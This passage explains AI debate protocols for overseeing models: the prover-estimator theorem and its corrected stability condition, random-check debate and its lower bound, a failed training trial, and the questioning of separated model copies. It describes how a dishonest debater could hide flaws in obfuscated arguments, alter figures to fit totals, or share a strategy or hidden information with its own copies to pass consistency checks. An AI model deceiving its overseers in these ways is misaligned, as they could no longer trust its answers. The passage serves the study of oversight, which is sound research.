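The main theorem has two halves. Completeness says that an honest Alice does well. It assumes that, for all but a small share $\gamma$ of questions, she can answer every subclaim she might raise, and that, again for all but a share $\gamma$, her splits are stable in a sense explained below. Then for at least $1 - 2\gamma$ of the questions, her expected payoff is at least

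$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any Bob, where $d$ is the number of times the debate splits a claim and $\rho$ measures how sensitive the claims are to errors in their subclaims.

Soundness says that a dishonest Alice does worse. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's main answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as Bob's computing power allows. An Alice who is right on half the questions can't earn much more than half of what an honest one earns. This half of the theorem doesn't need stability.

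Bob's side of the proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him. The construction starts with equal probabilities, finds a way for Alice to predict their errors, corrects them and repeats. Nobody can run this procedure because each correction uses the true answers, so training would have to find Bob by other means. The bound on his size also contains a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is more than ten billion for ten subclaims.

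The guarantee also holds on average over questions. If training reaches the equilibrium that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, but the payoff in a single debate doesn't show whether her answer was right.

### Stability and the corrected definition

A split is $\rho$-stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. More exactly, for every $\epsilon$ and every probability distribution over the subclaims' answers, if each answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, then the rule gives the wrong answer for the claim with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

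The claim with ten required subclaims has $\rho = 10$, as the opening calculation shows, so errors of 0.05 in each subclaim can produce an error of 0.50 in the whole. A claim that holds when most studies support it is more robust if two-thirds do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, which gives $\rho = 4$.

Stability matters because it limits how quickly Bob can shrink an error from one round to the next. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0.50 and each subclaim 0.95. He is coherent if he says that no two subclaims can fail together. Alice can then dispute only an error of 0.05, a tenth of his error on the whole claim. The protocol compensates by multiplying the rewards by $\rho$ in each round, so that Bob loses as much reward for the smaller error as he would have lost for the larger one a round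 earlier. This scaling also makes the guaranteed payoff shrink quickly with depth. With three levels of splits, it is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, such as the chance of the second subclaim given the first. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found the error and replaced these with each subclaim's overall probability. The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob allows a 5% chance that all ten are false. His overall probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.05, but given that the first is false, he is certain that the second is too, which is the largest possible error. The corrected definition covers this case, while one that allows only small errors in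 conditional probabilities would exclude it.

The correction makes the requirement stricter. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where 90% belief in each subclaim should lead to, say, 95% belief in the claim. Under the new definition, no way of splitting a claim can guarantee this increase if the claim is false whenever all its subclaims are false, because the subclaims might all be false at once 10% of the time.

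Even before the correction, Barnes wrote in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. An honest argument is too fragile for the protocol if every step must be correct, because Bob can defeat it by doubting each step a little, just as he would defeat a dishonest one. The protocol rejects both, which is safe but loses some true answers. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

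### Catching a lie by random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states a definite answer to each. She loses at once if those answers don't imply her answer to the claim. Bob can also win by showing that the split is too sensitive. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the rule, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

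If Alice's answer to the claim is wrong and her subanswers imply it, at least one of them must be wrong too. Bob doesn't need to know which. The calculated probabilities give him a chance of at least $1/\rho$ of landing on a wrong one in each round, and so at least $1/\rho^d$ of reaching a wrong answer at the bottom, where a person judges it. For a debate with three rounds, this gives:

| What the claim requires | $\rho$ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie | Debates for a 95% chance |
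|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of papers, when two-thirds support it | 4 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| All ten subclaims | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| A majority of 99 papers, when 50 support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 370,000 |

These guarantees hold for each question separately. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas Bob in prover-estimator debate has to adapt to a particular Alice.

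Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better. Any checker that is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the human verdicts are, needs at least $0.9\rho^d$ of them. If each claim requires ten subclaims, three levels of splitting give 1,000 claims at the bottom, so the checker needs at least 900 verdicts, nearly as many as checking every bottom claim would take. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated argument, with ten rounds of splitting in two, has $\rho = 2$ and $\rho^d = 1{,}024$, which is again the number of assertions at the bottom. Their suspicion that only random search would find the flaw was correct under these assumptions. To beat this limit, a protocol would have to use more than verdicts, such as knowledge of how people reach them.

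### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover and estimator on questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. The main models had 1 billion parameters, and two larger ones had 3 and 8 billion. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge.

The training didn't work. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without reliably improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50%.

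Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training. Their experiment can't establish this, because models that can't split a question coherently would fail under any incentives. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's verdicts instead of the protocol's rewards, so training never rewarded it for consistency between rounds. The debate trees were shallow, and nobody tried to hide a flaw. The trial shows how much a model must be able to do before the theory applies, but it provides little evidence on whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

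### Questioning answerers separately

Consistency checks become much stronger when the checker can question two answerers who can't communicate, instead of one debater who answers openly. Computer scientists study this setup in multi-prover interactive proofs, where a verifier with limited computing power questions provers with unlimited power. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that two separated provers can convince such a verifier of any statement in the class NEXP, whose proofs may be exponentially long. A single prover can do this only for statements in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most researchers believe PSPACE is smaller than NEXP.

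Separation helps because a lone prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. Suppose the company asks one copy of a model for the North's incidents in each of the twelve months, and the copy changes one month to make the year add up to a known total. A second copy, asked about one month chosen at random, has no information about which month the first copy changed. If it gives the original figure for that month, the chance of a mismatch is one in twelve. After 24 such tests with fresh copies, the chance of at least one mismatch is about 88%.

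Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, debaters can cross-examine copies of each other saved at the moment of a disputed statement. Each copy has no access to the rest of the debate. A debater who says early on that "the ice displaces more water" might later want this to mean the ice before it melts, or after. The saved copy has to choose a meaning before it is clear which one will help. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent specific claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

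People can't be copied, so the human trials used substitutes for copies. In one version, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the question. In another, the debaters revised their earlier moves if an answer surprised them. Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguity, and proved that it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters can answer every question about an obfuscated argument consistently and still not know where its flaw is.

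Prover-estimator debate uses a version of the same idea at the bottom of the tree. There Alice has to give the underlying evidence without seeing the debate, so that her answers come from one fixed body of evidence and can't be invented to suit the current dispute.

### Copies that share their training

The theorem behind two-prover proofs assumes that the provers can't communicate once the questions begin, but they may agree on a complete strategy beforehand. Copies of one model can be expected to give similar answers because they have the same training, and this similarity doesn't violate the theorem's assumptions. For example, if both copies had learned to subtract 50 incidents from May's count, they would pass the monthly test every time, but they would be following a shared strategy of the kind the theorem already takes into account.

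The theorem can allow for it because the verifier does more than compare answers. Separation forces the provers to answer from a fixed list, and the verifier then tests whether small parts of that list follow known rules. The provers must also encode the proof as a polynomial so that an error in one place shows up in many others, which makes a few random checks enough. An auditor of AI answers usually lacks both tools.

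The polynomial encoding requires an exact formula for what makes each step correct. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could provide one for human judgement, since this would mean reading the code behind people's verdicts. In the discussion of the Brown-Cohen and Irving post, Irving also notes that such an encoding can make almost any argument stable on paper, but only by adding questions the prover wouldn't know how to answer.

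Agreement between copies with shared training is not independent evidence of the truth. The tests on multiple-choice questions showed that models often make the same mistakes, and copies that all report what a person would believe can agree without communicating. If the human judge shares the mistake, even the human check at the bottom of the tree won't reveal it. Irving accepts that systematic bias in human judgement could make a tree of subclaims unsafe even if someone examined every branch.

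The ban on communication can fail as well. Two sessions with the same model are separate only if the question given to one copy contains no information about what the other has seen. In recursive schemes, one copy often writes the subquestions that another answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hidden information in subclaims as an unsolved problem. An auditor can reduce this risk by having someone else write or reword the questions.

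Using unrelated models would make agreement more informative, but it could weaken prover-estimator debate. Irving says the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, because a much stronger or very different Alice could build arguments that Bob can't assess. Two copies of one model meet this condition more easily because they share the same training, but that training also makes Bob more likely to share Alice's mistakes.
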